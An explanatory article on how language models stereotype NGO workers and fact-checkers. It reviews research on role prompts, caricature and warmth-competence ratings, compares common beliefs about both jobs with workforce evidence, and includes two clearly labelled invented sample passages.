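# How language models stereotype NGO workers and fact-checkers, and how to detect and remove the patterns

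## What it means to stereotype a job in generated text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write as someone with a particular job. A charity might want a field worker's diary for a fundraising appeal, or a teacher might want an interview with a fact-checker for a lesson on false news. The model has to invent the person, and it often invents a very similar one each time. A *role stereotype* is a trait that a model attaches to a job by default, when neither the user's instructions nor the facts of the case support it.

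An NGO worker works for a non-governmental organisation, such as an aid agency or a human rights group. A fact-checker checks public claims against evidence and publishes the result. Nobody seems to have published an audit of how models portray either job, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other occupations and demographic groups.

### Prompts, roles and voices

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. The model continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time: it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of documents to predict how each one continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires some working picture of people. Their example is a short story in which Linda wants a job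 reference from her ex-colleague David, who wants the same job. To continue it plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them is after, much as an author would. Developers then train the model further to answer as one particular character, a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. Explaining stereotypes requires only a weaker claim, that a model fills in a character from what its training documents contained about characters of that kind.

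A *role prompt* is an instruction to write as, or about, someone who holds a given job. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, collected five such prompts for each of 275 roles. One example is "Please be a programmer that loves to spend time debugging and problem solving". Because that prompt specifies the trait, a reply that portrays a programmer who loves debugging would not be stereotyping. The researchers then sorted the replies of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) by how fully each took on the role. Some replies took on the role fully and never mentioned being an AI, some kept the AI identity but showed attributes of the role, and some did not take on the role.

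A job label can change a model's output even when the output describes no character. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to five open-weight models, including one that asked for a happiness rating from 1 to 4. They asked the questions with and without an opening sentence such as "You are an average human being working as an accountant." The models could reply only with a number, but across 234 occupations their answers still shifted with the job.

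Writing *as* a fact-checker and writing *about* one are different tasks. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts that assign an identity directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and through an interview in which the speaker's identity comes out in an answer. Across five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families and 15 combinations of race and gender, the format alone changed how stereotyped the results were. This is probably because a fact-checker speaking in her own voice can show her job through her vocabulary, what she notices and which reasons she finds convincing, while a narrator describing her from outside has to give her a face, clothes and a gesture or two.

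The two can also mix. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." In more than one of the GPT-4 replies it prints, the speaker stands before a mirror, which lets them describe their own face in the first person. Such a description of an imagined individual, whether a model produces or receives it, is called a *persona*.

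### Stereotype, caricature, modal output

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, use the usual definition from psychology, in which a stereotype is a characteristic that people associate with a social category. *Marked Personas* uses a narrower definition, which also requires the association to reinforce an existing social hierarchy. The wider definition suits jobs better, since it is unclear where an NGO worker or a fact-checker stands in any hierarchy. A stereotype also differs from an impression, which concerns one person, as Deas and McKeown (2025) explain in *Artificial Impressions*. For example, finding a fact-checker curt after reading her emails is an impression, while expecting her to be curt because of her job is a stereotype.

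To find out how naming a job changes a text, a researcher needs *baseline text*, which is output from the same prompt with the job removed or replaced by a neutral word such as "person". "Person" is not perfectly neutral, because English speakers often take it to mean a man. A word that is significantly more frequent in text about the role than in the baseline is a *marked word*. Marked words are only possible stereotypes, since some simply belong to the subject, as "source" does in text about fact-checkers.

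*Caricature* is a stronger charge, for which *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) sets two conditions. A reader or classifier must be able to tell the text from the baseline, and the text must exaggerate the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic. In one example, GPT-4 stayed on the topic of computers and electronics when prompted to answer as a "person", but turned to identity and activism when prompted to answer as a nonbinary person. A role may legitimately influence what someone says, and *CoMPosT* explicitly says that a recognisable difference alone is not caricature.

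*Modal output* means that a model keeps generating the most common version of a character where real people vary, a pattern visible only across many texts. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Within each occupation, the models mostly assigned one gender. They contrast this with "distributional" output, which varies across groups as a real workforce does. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) uses "flatten" for a closely related loss of variety, which it demonstrates with four models and 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities.

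Names make the pattern easy to see. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Elara, Elias and Leo are among the five most frequent names in model-written stories in all four languages it covers. Leo is also popular with French parents, but they give it to 0.7% of babies, while 16.6% of characters in the French stories have it. Two characters drawn at random from those stories would both be named Leo about once in 36 tries, compared with about once in 20,000 at the rate of French births. The sum of this chance over all names is the *collision rate*, the probability that two items drawn at random from a batch are identical. Banning a name such as Elara may not lower the collision rate, because the model may use another name just as often instead, which is called *displacement*.

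### Warmth and competence

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) describes stereotypes along two dimensions, *warmth* (perceived good intention) and *competence* (perceived ability). These reflect what people want to know about a stranger, namely whether he means well and whether he can act on his intentions. In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 social groups on five-point scales, reporting how American society views each group rather than their own opinions. The warmth items were tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere; the competence items were competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent. High and low values on the two dimensions give four combinations.

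| Warmth | Competence | Typical feeling | Examples in Fiske and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Admiration, pride | One's own group, close allies |
| High | Low | Pity, sympathy | Elderly people, disabled people, housewives |
| Low | High | Envy, jealousy | Rich people, Asians, Jews, feminists |
| Low | Low | Contempt, disgust, anger | Welfare recipients, poor people |

In this model, perceived status predicts perceived competence, and perceived competition predicts a perceived lack of warmth. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, cite later work that links each combination of warmth and competence to behaviour towards the group, with groups seen as low in both more often the target of both harassment and neglect. They also applied the model, previously used with questionnaires, to generated stories and descriptions by measuring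 how close the words in a text are to warmth terms and to competence terms.

Warmth and competence do not cover every stereotype. When Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories, these two dimensions accounted for only about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B and 63% of those from Llama 3. Covering roughly 90% took 14 dimensions, including appearance, emotion and political or religious belief. A fact-checker's glasses fall under appearance, so a warmth-and-competence score would miss them. Ratings can also hide a difference in emphasis. Americans rate nurses and doctors about equally high on both dimensions, but in their own words they mostly describe nurses as warm and doctors as competent. Descriptions of an NGO worker could similarly leave out her competence without denying it.

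Compliments such as "passionate", "warm" and "meticulous" can still be stereotypes, because a stereotype is a trait attached to a category of people, whether or not it is flattering. Fiske and colleagues argue that praise for either warmth or competence often works together with a low opinion of the other. In their account, people like the members of a low-status group for being kind but think little of their abilities, and see no reason to change the group's position. They credit successful competitors with ability, which explains the success, but consider them cold, which excuses resenting them. *Are Dietitians With Obesity Perceived as Competent and Warm?*, a Brazilian study that applies the model to a profession, notes that the flattering part of a stereotype can mask the unflattering part and make the stereotype acceptable even to the people it describes.

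How far this argument applies to professions is an open question. The 23 groups included house cleaners, migrant workers and businesswomen, but not NGO workers or fact-checkers, and neither job is an obvious case of a subordinate group. The practical lesson still applies, because models stereotype most readily through flattery. The answers that Nicolas and Caliskan collected were positive on average for ChatGPT and Mixtral and neutral for the base version of Llama 3, which had no chatbot training. In *Marked Personas*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used "tall" and "athletic" from a published list of stereotypes about Black Americans but never used "lazy" or "violent". The study's marked words also include "strength" and "resilience", which sound like praise but become a stereotype when every Black woman in the batch has them. A search for insults would have found very little in either study.

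At least one model may internally represent a contrast close to the one between the two jobs. Lu and colleagues analysed the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it writes) for each role. In Llama 3.3 70B, the third-largest direction of variation has the idealist, the evangelist and the altruist near one end and the robot, the mathematician and the examiner near the other. They label it "passionate" to "robotic", with a question mark, and the other two models do not show quite the same direction. This evidence is suggestive at most, because neither NGO workers nor fact-checkers are among the ten roles listed at the direction's extremes.

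### Two sample passages

Suppose one user writes, "You are an NGO worker. In about 60 words, describe your day after a rumour spread that the town's water is unsafe," and another sends the same prompt for a fact-checker. Both replies below are made-up examples, not output from any tested model. The name Elara comes from the study of fictional names. Sarah Chen comes from the grading instructions of Lu and colleagues, which use it as an example of a human name a model might make up for itself.

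The NGO worker:

> I'm Elara, and I have given twelve years to people the world forgot. When the rumour about the water spread, I drove to the clinic with test kits and my heart in my throat. A little girl took my hand and would not let go. Officials shrugged. I fought for her anyway, because somebody has to, and because hope is stubborn.

The fact-checker:

> My name is Sarah Chen. I do not do small talk. I adjusted my glasses and read the post about the water again, slowly. It cited no laboratory. I rang the utility, asked for the test results and compared the dates. Everyone else in the newsroom had panicked. I had not. The truth is cold, precise and patient, and so am I.

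Stereotypes can enter these passages on three layers, and some of the content belongs to none of them.

| Layer | NGO worker | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Who the person is | Elara, twelve years in the field | Sarah Chen, with glasses |
| Traits and words | "my heart in my throat", "fought", "hope is stubborn" | "I do not do small talk", "cold, precise and patient" |
| Part in the story | Rescuer, with a child as victim and officials as the obstacle | Lone guardian of the truth among colleagues who panic |
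| Job content | Drives to the clinic with test kits | Sees that the post cites no laboratory, rings the utility, compares dates |

A character's *narrative role* is the part they play, such as hero, villain or victim. It helps to keep the layers separate because fixing one can leave the others unchanged. An NGO worker renamed Tomasz, for example, can still be the hero who rescues the girl. Traits are the hardest layer to identify, since a text can convey them without naming them. Deas and McKeown had Llama 3.1 8B write a message from a user who was "caring" and "unintelligent", and it produced a friendly request, full of spelling mistakes, for help with a new laptop. They also used the trait pair "friendly and meticulous", a reminder that someone careful about detail need not be cold.

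The passages also differ in how close they come to caricature. By the end, Elara's passage is mostly about her feelings and barely mentions the water. Sarah Chen's is just as stereotyped, but most of it is about the water, and the reader learns what she did about it.

### Job content or stereotype

We need a rule to separate the last row of the table from the others, because people cross that line without noticing. Fiske and colleagues mention a theory of gender stereotypes in which observers infer traits from behaviour that a role demands. Something similar can happen with jobs. A fact-checker rereads a post and looks for its source because her job requires it, and an observer guesses from this that she is fussy and joyless.

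A feature of a generated character reflects the job if someone without it could not do the job as the prompt describes it. Fact-checkers have to work with sources, so sources in the text reflect the job. They don't have to be humourless or wear glasses, so a model that always gives them these traits is reproducing a stereotype. Similarly, Elara needs the test kits for her job, but she doesn't need the child's hand in hers or the stubborn hope. If the user asks for a grim fact-checker with glasses, the model is not stereotyping by writing one.

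Detecting a stereotype requires counting how often a detail appears in a batch of texts and comparing that figure with the baseline. A single story about a humourless fact-checker or one who wears glasses proves nothing, because some fact-checkers are like that. For gender, ethnicity and age, figures on the real workforce provide a second comparison. If three quarters of the people in an occupation are women, a batch with about the same share matches the occupation, but one with only women does not. Van der Linden and colleagues add that such statistics describe the current workforce and should not be mistaken for an ideal.

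Some words are hard to classify as either job content or stereotype. Fact-checking requires care, so "meticulous" can reasonably count as job content when it describes how a fact-checker handles a claim. It becomes a stereotype when it also describes how she eats lunch and talks to her sister. "Passionate" is harder to justify as job content, since an aid worker can deliver clean water competently without feeling passionate about it.

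## What people believe about NGO workers and fact-checkers, and who does the work

Language models learn about NGO workers and fact-checkers from what people write about them, including fundraising appeals, memoirs, news reports, novels and complaints. It is hard to trace any one sentence of a model's output to these sources, but researchers can find out which beliefs people commonly hold about the two jobs and how well those beliefs fit the people who do them. Most of the evidence on NGO workers concerns humanitarian aid, so it leaves out the many NGOs that lobby parliaments or monitor prisons. The staff totals also usually include people at UN agencies and the Red Cross, which are not NGOs in the ordinary sense.

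### Warm charities, competent firms

*Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner, 2010) reports three experiments on how consumers judge organisations. In the first, 127 participants at Stanford University (average age 21) looked at a messenger bag from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Half saw a web address ending in ".org", which suggests a nonprofit, and half saw one ending in ".com". They then rated Mozilla from 1 to 7 on 40 traits. The ratings for warm, kind and generous made up the warmth score, and those for competent, effective and efficient made up the competence score. The later experiments used the same scores with other products and added a cue that might make the organisation look more capable.

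| Experiment | Warmth, nonprofit / firm | Competence, nonprofit / firm | Competence with the cue, nonprofit / firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla bag, 127 people | 4.22 / 3.64 | 5.29 / 5.64 | No cue |
| World of Good laptop bags, 125 people | 4.88 / 4.31 | 4.44 / 5.29 | 5.04 / 4.69 |
| gDitty activity tracker, 154 people | 4.68 / 4.24 | 3.91 / 5.03 | 4.92 / 4.48 |

Participants rated the nonprofit as warmer and less competent every time they saw no cue. The gap in competence disappeared when the cue was present (the nonprofit's small lead in the last column is not statistically significant). In the first experiment, participants also rated the nonprofit version of Mozilla as needier and the commercial version as greedier.

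The cue in the second experiment was an endorsement from either the *Wall Street Journal* or the *Detroit Free Press*, which people in a pretest had found much less credible. This cue also changed what people wanted to buy. With the *Free Press* endorsement, willingness to buy was 4.08 for the nonprofit and 4.96 for the firm. With the *Journal* endorsement, it was 4.75 for the nonprofit and 3.92 for the firm, and participants said they admired the nonprofit more. An endorsement from a credible newspaper was therefore enough to overcome the low opinion of the nonprofit's competence.

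In the third experiment, the cue was only an advertisement for magazines about money, which half the participants saw beforehand in an unrelated newspaper article. This result deserves less weight because other researchers have often failed to reproduce effects that earlier studies attributed to reminders of money.

The web address was also a fairly weak signal, because even participants who saw ".org" mostly thought Mozilla was a business. But when Aaker and colleagues directly told another 123 adults that Mozilla was a nonprofit or a for-profit, they found similar gaps of about 0.4 points in each direction.

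Whether people see nonprofits as less competent seems to depend on what the organisation does. Xu (2019), in *The Perceived Difference*, asked 1,208 people online about two invented social enterprises, one in daycare and one in recycling. The descriptions presented each as a nonprofit, as a for-profit business, or with no label. People again rated the nonprofit as warmer than the business, by nearly half a standard deviation in both industries. They rated it as no less competent, and in some conditions as slightly more competent. The enterprise with no label scored about as well as the nonprofit, which suggests that people were marking the business down for seeking a profit rather than giving the nonprofit extra credit.

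Warmth is therefore the safer prediction for what a model might have absorbed. Even that prediction assumes that beliefs about organisations extend to the people who work for them, since both studies covered sellers of goods and services, not employees. Someone might consider a charity badly run and still trust a nurse who works for it. Aaker and colleagues take no position on whether the stereotype is accurate. They cite reports that nonprofits tend to promote people for commitment to the mission and firms for ability, but add that these are not large studies.

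### Missionaries, mercenaries and misfits

Aid workers have harsher names for one another. Stirrat's *Mercenaries, Missionaries and Misfits* (2008) examines three stereotypes of the development worker: the missionary, who serves a cause; the mercenary, who comes for the money; and the misfit, who never fitted in at home. Adlam's *Mercenary Missionary Misfit* (2010) quotes, on a blog, an abstract that appears to be Stirrat's. According to the abstract, some individuals come close to one type, but most people move between them over a career and even within a single day. It also describes all three as versions of a modern "white man's burden", the supposed duty of white people to improve everyone else.

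The joke has long appeared in writing that a model can learn from. *The impact of emergency aid work on personal relationships* (Snelling, 2018) calls it an old one in the sector. The blog post *The moral career of a humanitarian aid worker* quotes the novel *Missionary, Mercenary, Mystic, Misfit*, in which an aid worker remembers reading the description somewhere and finds it truer the longer he stays.

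Snelling, who interviewed six experienced expatriate staff of one international NGO, summarises earlier work in which aid workers wanted to help others but also wanted to feel needed and fulfilled. One of those studies distinguishes passion that people choose freely, in keeping with their values, from obsessive passion driven by a need for acceptance or self-esteem. People with obsessive passion tend to carry on even when the work is harming them, which puts them at risk of burnout. A story that only calls its aid worker "passionate" leaves out this distinction.

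According to E-International Relations, the anthropologist Anne-Meike Fechter objects in *The Personal and the Professional in Aid Work* that debates about aid leave out the personal side of the job. Fechter suggests this is because people think of aid as selfless and sometimes self-sacrificing, and so feel it is improper to dwell on aid workers' difficulties. In *Inside the Everyday Lives of Development Workers*, Fechter and Hindman (2011) try to fill this gap with accounts of the social world of aid staff. The book includes few typical aid professionals, because most of the people interviewed thought of themselves as engineers, educators or missionaries. In one chapter, Sara de Jong argues against classifying what NGO workers do as either altruistic or selfish.

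### Nine in ten work in their own country

The best-known image of the aid worker is the white saviour, a Westerner who gives up a comfortable life to rescue people in a poor country. An article in The Conversation describes the common idea of a selfless traveller from the developed world, most probably white, but reports that about 90% of aid workers are nationals of the country they work in. Oxfam's *The humanitarian system is on the edge of the abyss* gives the same share for a workforce of around 632,000 people in crisis settings. DevelopmentAid's *World Humanitarian Day 2025* (2025) puts it at 93% and reports that over 40% of humanitarian workers are women.

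These counts date from the start of the decade, and the workforce has shrunk since. Federalna's *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026) reports an estimate by Jennifer Doherty, a co-author of the *State of the Humanitarian System 2026*, that up to 23% of humanitarian jobs disappeared in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure for the share of staff who are nationals, but the cuts cannot have changed it much. Even if 90% of staff were nationals beforehand and every lost job belonged to one of them, foreigners would make up only about 13% of those who remained. If half the narrators in a batch of stories set in crisis countries are foreigners from Europe or North America, the model is overrepresenting that group several times over.

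National staff also bear most of the danger. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) counts 1,187 aid workers as victims of major security incidents in 2025, of whom 350 died, 186 of them in Gaza. All but one of the 350 were national staff, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Aid worker deaths near record high in 2025* (2026). Save the Children's *World Humanitarian Day* (2026) reports that 3,496 national staff and 134 international staff were victims of attacks in the five years to July 2026. It adds that attacks on international staff tend to get more attention. If that holds for news coverage, a model's training documents will cover attacks on international staff far out of proportion to the number of victims.

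NGO work can mean something different to national staff than to expatriates. The article in The Conversation draws on interviews with more than 100 Kenyans and expatriates in humanitarian, development and human rights organisations in Kenya. Friends and family of the Western staff often saw the work as heroic self-sacrifice. The Kenyans' families saw it as a well-paid job that supported several relatives, at an estimated 2,300 US dollars a month in the remote county of Turkana. "Here they don't see me as a hero, hell no!" said a Kenyan woman who worked in a refugee camp there. Kenyan staff in Turkana saw their partners and children only every eight to ten weeks, and sometimes spent two days of a week's leave travelling. Some had done this for more than ten years. They also made sacrifices, but for a steady income as well as for ideals, and the saviour image doesn't account for both motives.

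Scholars have sometimes repeated the image of the aid worker as a cosmopolitan, globally mobile figure. Van Voorst (2019), in *Praxis and paradigms of local and expatriate workers in 'Aidland'*, borrows the term "humanitarian archetype" for this figure, on whom much of the research has concentrated. One line of that research explains aid work by the attraction of risk, which makes little sense for someone who already lives near the danger. Van Voorst interviewed 30 practitioners, each with at least seven years' experience, and found consistent differences in how national and expatriate staff saw and dealt with the problems of their work.

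Replacing the stereotype of the white foreigner with an equally fixed "local" would also be a mistake. Van Voorst points out that many workers whom the literature calls local grew up or trained in the global North, or come from another part of the country. Many expatriates come from the global South. Roth's *The Paradoxes of Aid Work* emphasises that aid work covers many occupations and forms of employment. NGO workers include accountants who work in their home towns and truck drivers.

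### Foreign agents and comfortable professionals

One of the two main hostile portrayals of NGO workers is that they serve a foreign power. Russia wrote this suspicion into law in 2012 by requiring NGOs to register as "foreign agents" if they had foreign funding and engaged in activities it counted as political. Humanitarian workers face suspicion in other countries too. Van Voorst writes that host communities do not see them as neutral or impartial, even where they claim to follow those principles, and that governments, armed groups and donors all use aid to justify themselves. State actors detained or arrested 280 aid workers in 2025, according to Humanitarian Outcomes, although that total does not show what the authorities accused them of.

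The suspicion is partly based on fact, because much of the money comes from abroad and its donors have interests. Devex's *These 5 questions will define the future of aid in 2026* reports that direct funding for local groups has stagnated, despite a decade of commitments to raise it to 25%. It is fair to ask who pays for a clinic and what they ask in return, but that is no reason to portray every nurse there as a spy.

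The other version, which also has evidence behind it, is the self-serving professional who lives well on other people's misery. In the Kenyan study, most expatriates based in Nairobi had senior, fairly well-paid jobs and lived in luxury apartments or townhouses near the office, while many of their Kenyan colleagues lived far away to afford a family home. Allegra Lab's *Breakfast in Aidland* (2016) describes how the vast majority of expatriate aid workers in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, employed household staff, usually a cook, guards and a gardener. Local upper- and middle-class families did the same. Van Voorst cites an observation from 1995 that a "very effective glass ceiling" inside aid organisations kept national staff from promotion and influence over policy, and thinks the problem may have grown worse since.

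The most serious criticism concerns abuse. In 2018 the public learned of sexual abuse during Oxfam's response to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Agencies then set up a scheme to share information about job applicants' past misconduct. AIDMI's *Crisis affected populations' accountability and dignity* (2024) reports that employers used the scheme in 31,000 recruitment processes, and that it prevented 142 potential hires in 2021 alone. Those figures do not measure how common abuse is, because the scheme can only identify people whose earlier employers knew of misconduct and recorded it. AIDMI also reports that 73% of aid recipients felt that aid workers treated them with dignity, up from 68% in the previous study period, which leaves 27% who did not say so.

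Criticism backed by evidence is not a stereotype. A model asked to write about the Haiti scandal should include the abuse, and a story about pay in Nairobi would be hard to write without mentioning the townhouses. Giving every aid worker the same faults is a stereotype, as is portraying every foreign one as a saviour, although some do give up comfortable lives to do this work.

### The neutral arbiter and the partisan censor

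Fact-checkers have two opposite reputations, and their profession encourages the favourable one. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, has had a code of principles since 2016. Its signatories promise to be nonpartisan, to correct their mistakes openly, and to disclose their sources, methods and funding. A reader could easily imagine a fact-checker as someone without opinions who simply compares claims with the facts.

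Fact-checking requires judgement. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (Graves, 2017) breaks the work down into choosing a claim, contacting the person who made it, tracing its origin, consulting experts and showing readers how the verdict was reached. Several of these steps involve talking to people. For example, a fact-checker may have to persuade a politician's press office to explain a number, then choose between two economists who disagree about it. Graves studied American political fact-checking, and other teams spend more of their time on doctored photographs or health rumours.

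Americans are split over whether fact-checkers are fair. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2019, half of US adults said that fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides, and 48% said that they tend to favour one side. Among Republicans, 70% said that they favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats and 47% of independents. The survey predates Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He called the fact-checkers "too politically biased".

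Party hostility on this scale is not universal. Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2020), in *How Politics Shape Views Toward Fact-Checking*, surveyed 6,067 people in six European countries and found generally positive attitudes. Swedes and Germans were more familiar with fact-checking and more accepting of it than Italians, Spaniards, French people and Poles. People on the right liked it less, but dissatisfaction with democracy and hostility to the European Union predicted dislike more consistently. The "partisan fact-checker" is therefore partly an American stereotype. A model might still put this character in a story set in Stockholm, because so much of the English-language argument about fact-checking is American.

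Critics have evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts depend on judgement. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared the ratings of PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement, and when they did, they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on claims in between. *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found closer agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. After allowing for small differences between the rating scales, it found conflicting verdicts on only one of 749 matching claims. Both results can be true, and the small differences that the second study allowed for may still matter a great deal to the politician being rated.

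Fact-checkers who agree with each other may still share a bias, for instance in which claims they select. But a higher number of false ratings for one party doesn't prove bias, because that party's politicians may have made more false statements. A critic would have to show that fact-checkers treat comparable claims from the two parties differently, or check one party's claims while passing over comparable claims from the other.

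The charge of censorship is easier to assess. Under Meta's programme, fact-checkers rated posts and attached an explanation. Meta then reduced the spread of posts it had labelled false. The fact-checkers could not delete anything, but they knew that a post could lose much of its audience because of a rating, so calling them mere commentators would be too generous. The distinction now matters to visa applicants. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the US State Department had told consular officers to look for work in fact-checking, among other fields, when vetting applicants for involvement in censorship.

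Critics can also reasonably ask how independently a fact-checking organisation judges a platform that pays it. The International Fact-Checking Network found in its survey of fact-checking organisations for 2023 that Meta's programme and grants were their main sources of income. The network surveys organisations, so its reports are a poor guide to the age, background or temperament of the people who work in them. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted about 440 active projects in more than 100 countries in 2025, and no single type of person is likely to be typical of them all. No survey appears to support the stereotype of the cold, humourless fact-checker in the earlier example.

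### Beliefs and evidence compared

| Common belief | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| NGO workers are kind but not very capable | People rate nonprofits as warmer than firms. Aaker and colleagues found lower ratings for competence; Xu did not | Whether people judge the workers as they judge the organisations |
| The typical aid worker is a white Westerner | About 90% of humanitarian staff are nationals of the country they work in | The exact share after the job losses of 2025, and the share in NGOs outside humanitarian aid |
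| Aid workers are selfless heroes | Many want to help; many also need the income, or want to feel needed | How common each motive is among national staff |
| Aid workers live in comfort at others' expense | True of many expatriates in Nairobi and Kigali; The Conversation describes long separations from family among Kenyan staff | How pay and living conditions compare across countries |
| NGO workers serve foreign powers | Many NGOs depend on foreign money | How often donors influence what individual workers do |
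| Fact-checkers are neutral arbiters | Signatories promise nonpartisanship, but choosing and rating claims takes judgement | How far personal views affect which claims they choose |
| Fact-checkers are partisan | In 2019, 70% of US Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought they favoured one side | Whether they treat comparable claims from each side differently |
| Fact-checkers censor | On Meta's platforms they rated posts, and Meta limited the spread of those labelled false | How much their expectation of that penalty influenced the ratings |
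| Fact-checkers are cold and humourless | No supporting survey appears to exist | Their temperament, and most of their demographics |

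## What a job title in the prompt changes

A model does not necessarily apply people's beliefs described above every time a prompt names an NGO worker or a fact-checker. The simplest test is to ask a model the same question with and without the job title and compare the answers. Researchers have done this for hundreds of occupations, but hardly ever for these two.

### 234 jobs on a map of values

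Eren and colleagues made the widest comparison, asking Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS ten questions from large international surveys of values. The questions cover topics such as happiness, trust in other people, authority, religion, national pride and signing petitions. Social scientists use the answers to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular ones.

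To place a job on this map, the researchers take the model's answer to each of the ten questions, subtract the average human answer, and divide by the standard deviation of the human answers: z = (x − μ) / σ. Two weighted sums of the ten z values then give the job's position on the two axes. The weights come from a statistical analysis of the human surveys and are the same for every job, so two jobs can end up in different places only if the model answered differently for them. The researchers then rescale the result to fit the usual map and average it over several wordings of the prompt, such as "average human being" and "typical human being".

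With most job titles, the answers fell on the self-expression side, close to Protestant Europe and its neighbours on the map. Changing the job title moved the answers within this Western area but seldom out of it. The paper does not print its full list of 234 occupations, and it does not discuss NGO workers or fact-checkers, though some of the occupations it does discuss are reasonable analogues.

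| Occupation or field | Possible analogue for | Average position across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Community organizer | NGO worker who campaigns | Toward self-expression, near Protestant Europe |
| Social and community services | NGO worker who helps people locally | Far toward self-expression, near Protestant Europe |
| Disaster response coordinator | Aid worker in an emergency | Near the centre, in the same area as police officers and judges |
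| Auditor | Fact-checker who checks figures | Toward the secular side, often nearest the Confucian countries |
| Forensic analyst | Fact-checker who examines evidence | Toward the secular side, often nearest the Confucian countries |
| Librarian | Fact-checker who traces sources | Toward self-expression, near Protestant Europe |

We can't use the map to tell where a model would place NGO workers or fact-checkers, because the result depends on which similar jobs we compare. The community organizer and the auditor fit the familiar contrast between an open, expressive NGO worker and a reserved fact-checker, but the librarian, standing in for the fact-checker, is more expressive than the disaster response coordinator. The map does show that models treat job titles as information about a person's values, even when the question has nothing to do with work.

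Another reason for caution is that Eren and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the list of occupations, so a model strongly influenced which jobs they tested. The averages also hide differences between models. In the larger GPT-OSS model, the jobs closest to the Confucian countries were in insurance, investment and auditing, while in Llama 3.3 they were skilled technical and service jobs. Each survey answer is also a single number, so knowing that a model's community organizer would sign a petition doesn't tell us whether its stories would show her holding a sick child's hand. The researchers add that the positions describe the models' associations and should not be taken for the values of real auditors or organizers.

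### Models told that they work for an NGO

At least two studies have given a language model the role of an NGO worker. The first, *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), used 17 questions from a long-running survey of environmental attitudes in Germany. Seven measure feelings, such as anger when Germany misses its climate targets, and ten measure judgements, such as whether economic growth has natural limits. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, answered the questions in 11 roles, with no role, and as a "helpful assistant".

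All three models scored higher on both feelings and judgements when given the role of someone at an environmental NGO than with no role. Their answers as a chief financial officer or a start-up employee were closer to those they gave with no role, but often scored lower.

Part of this shift follows from the job itself, since people who campaign for the environment usually think it needs protection. Anger is harder to justify this way, because the NGO's bookkeeper can do her job well without it. The wording also matters. Kunkel and colleagues call the role an NGO "advocate" in one place and an employee in another, and "advocate" already implies conviction. The role description also includes the NGO's cause, so the result may not apply to a prompt that says only "NGO worker".

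The study also measured how far roles shifted each model's answers, as a distance on a plane with feelings on one axis and judgements on the other. Averaged over six professional roles, the shift was 1.28 points for GPT-5.2, 1.68 for Claude and 2.03 for Grok. A model can respond strongly to a label and still be wrong about the people it describes. When the researchers named five groups identified in the German survey, such as "committed" environmentalists, and compared the models' answers with those groups' real positions, Grok missed by an average of 1.95 points, Claude by 2.25 and GPT-5.2 by 2.29. For Claude and GPT-5.2, these errors were larger than the average shift produced by the professional roles.

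The second study, *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025), had three models write replies to hate speech. One prompt assigned no role, another asked for the reply of an NGO worker trying to reduce hateful language online, and a third also asked the NGO worker to be compassionate. One of the two datasets contains 5,003 hateful messages, each with a reply by NGO workers, which allows a comparison between the models' replies and those of real workers. The table gives the average number of words per reply.

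| Writer | No role | NGO worker | Compassionate NGO worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2 | 88.9 | 100.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.5 | 106.4 | 121.8 |
| Command R 7B | 64.8 | 92.8 | 98.1 |
| Real NGO workers | – | 24.8 | – |

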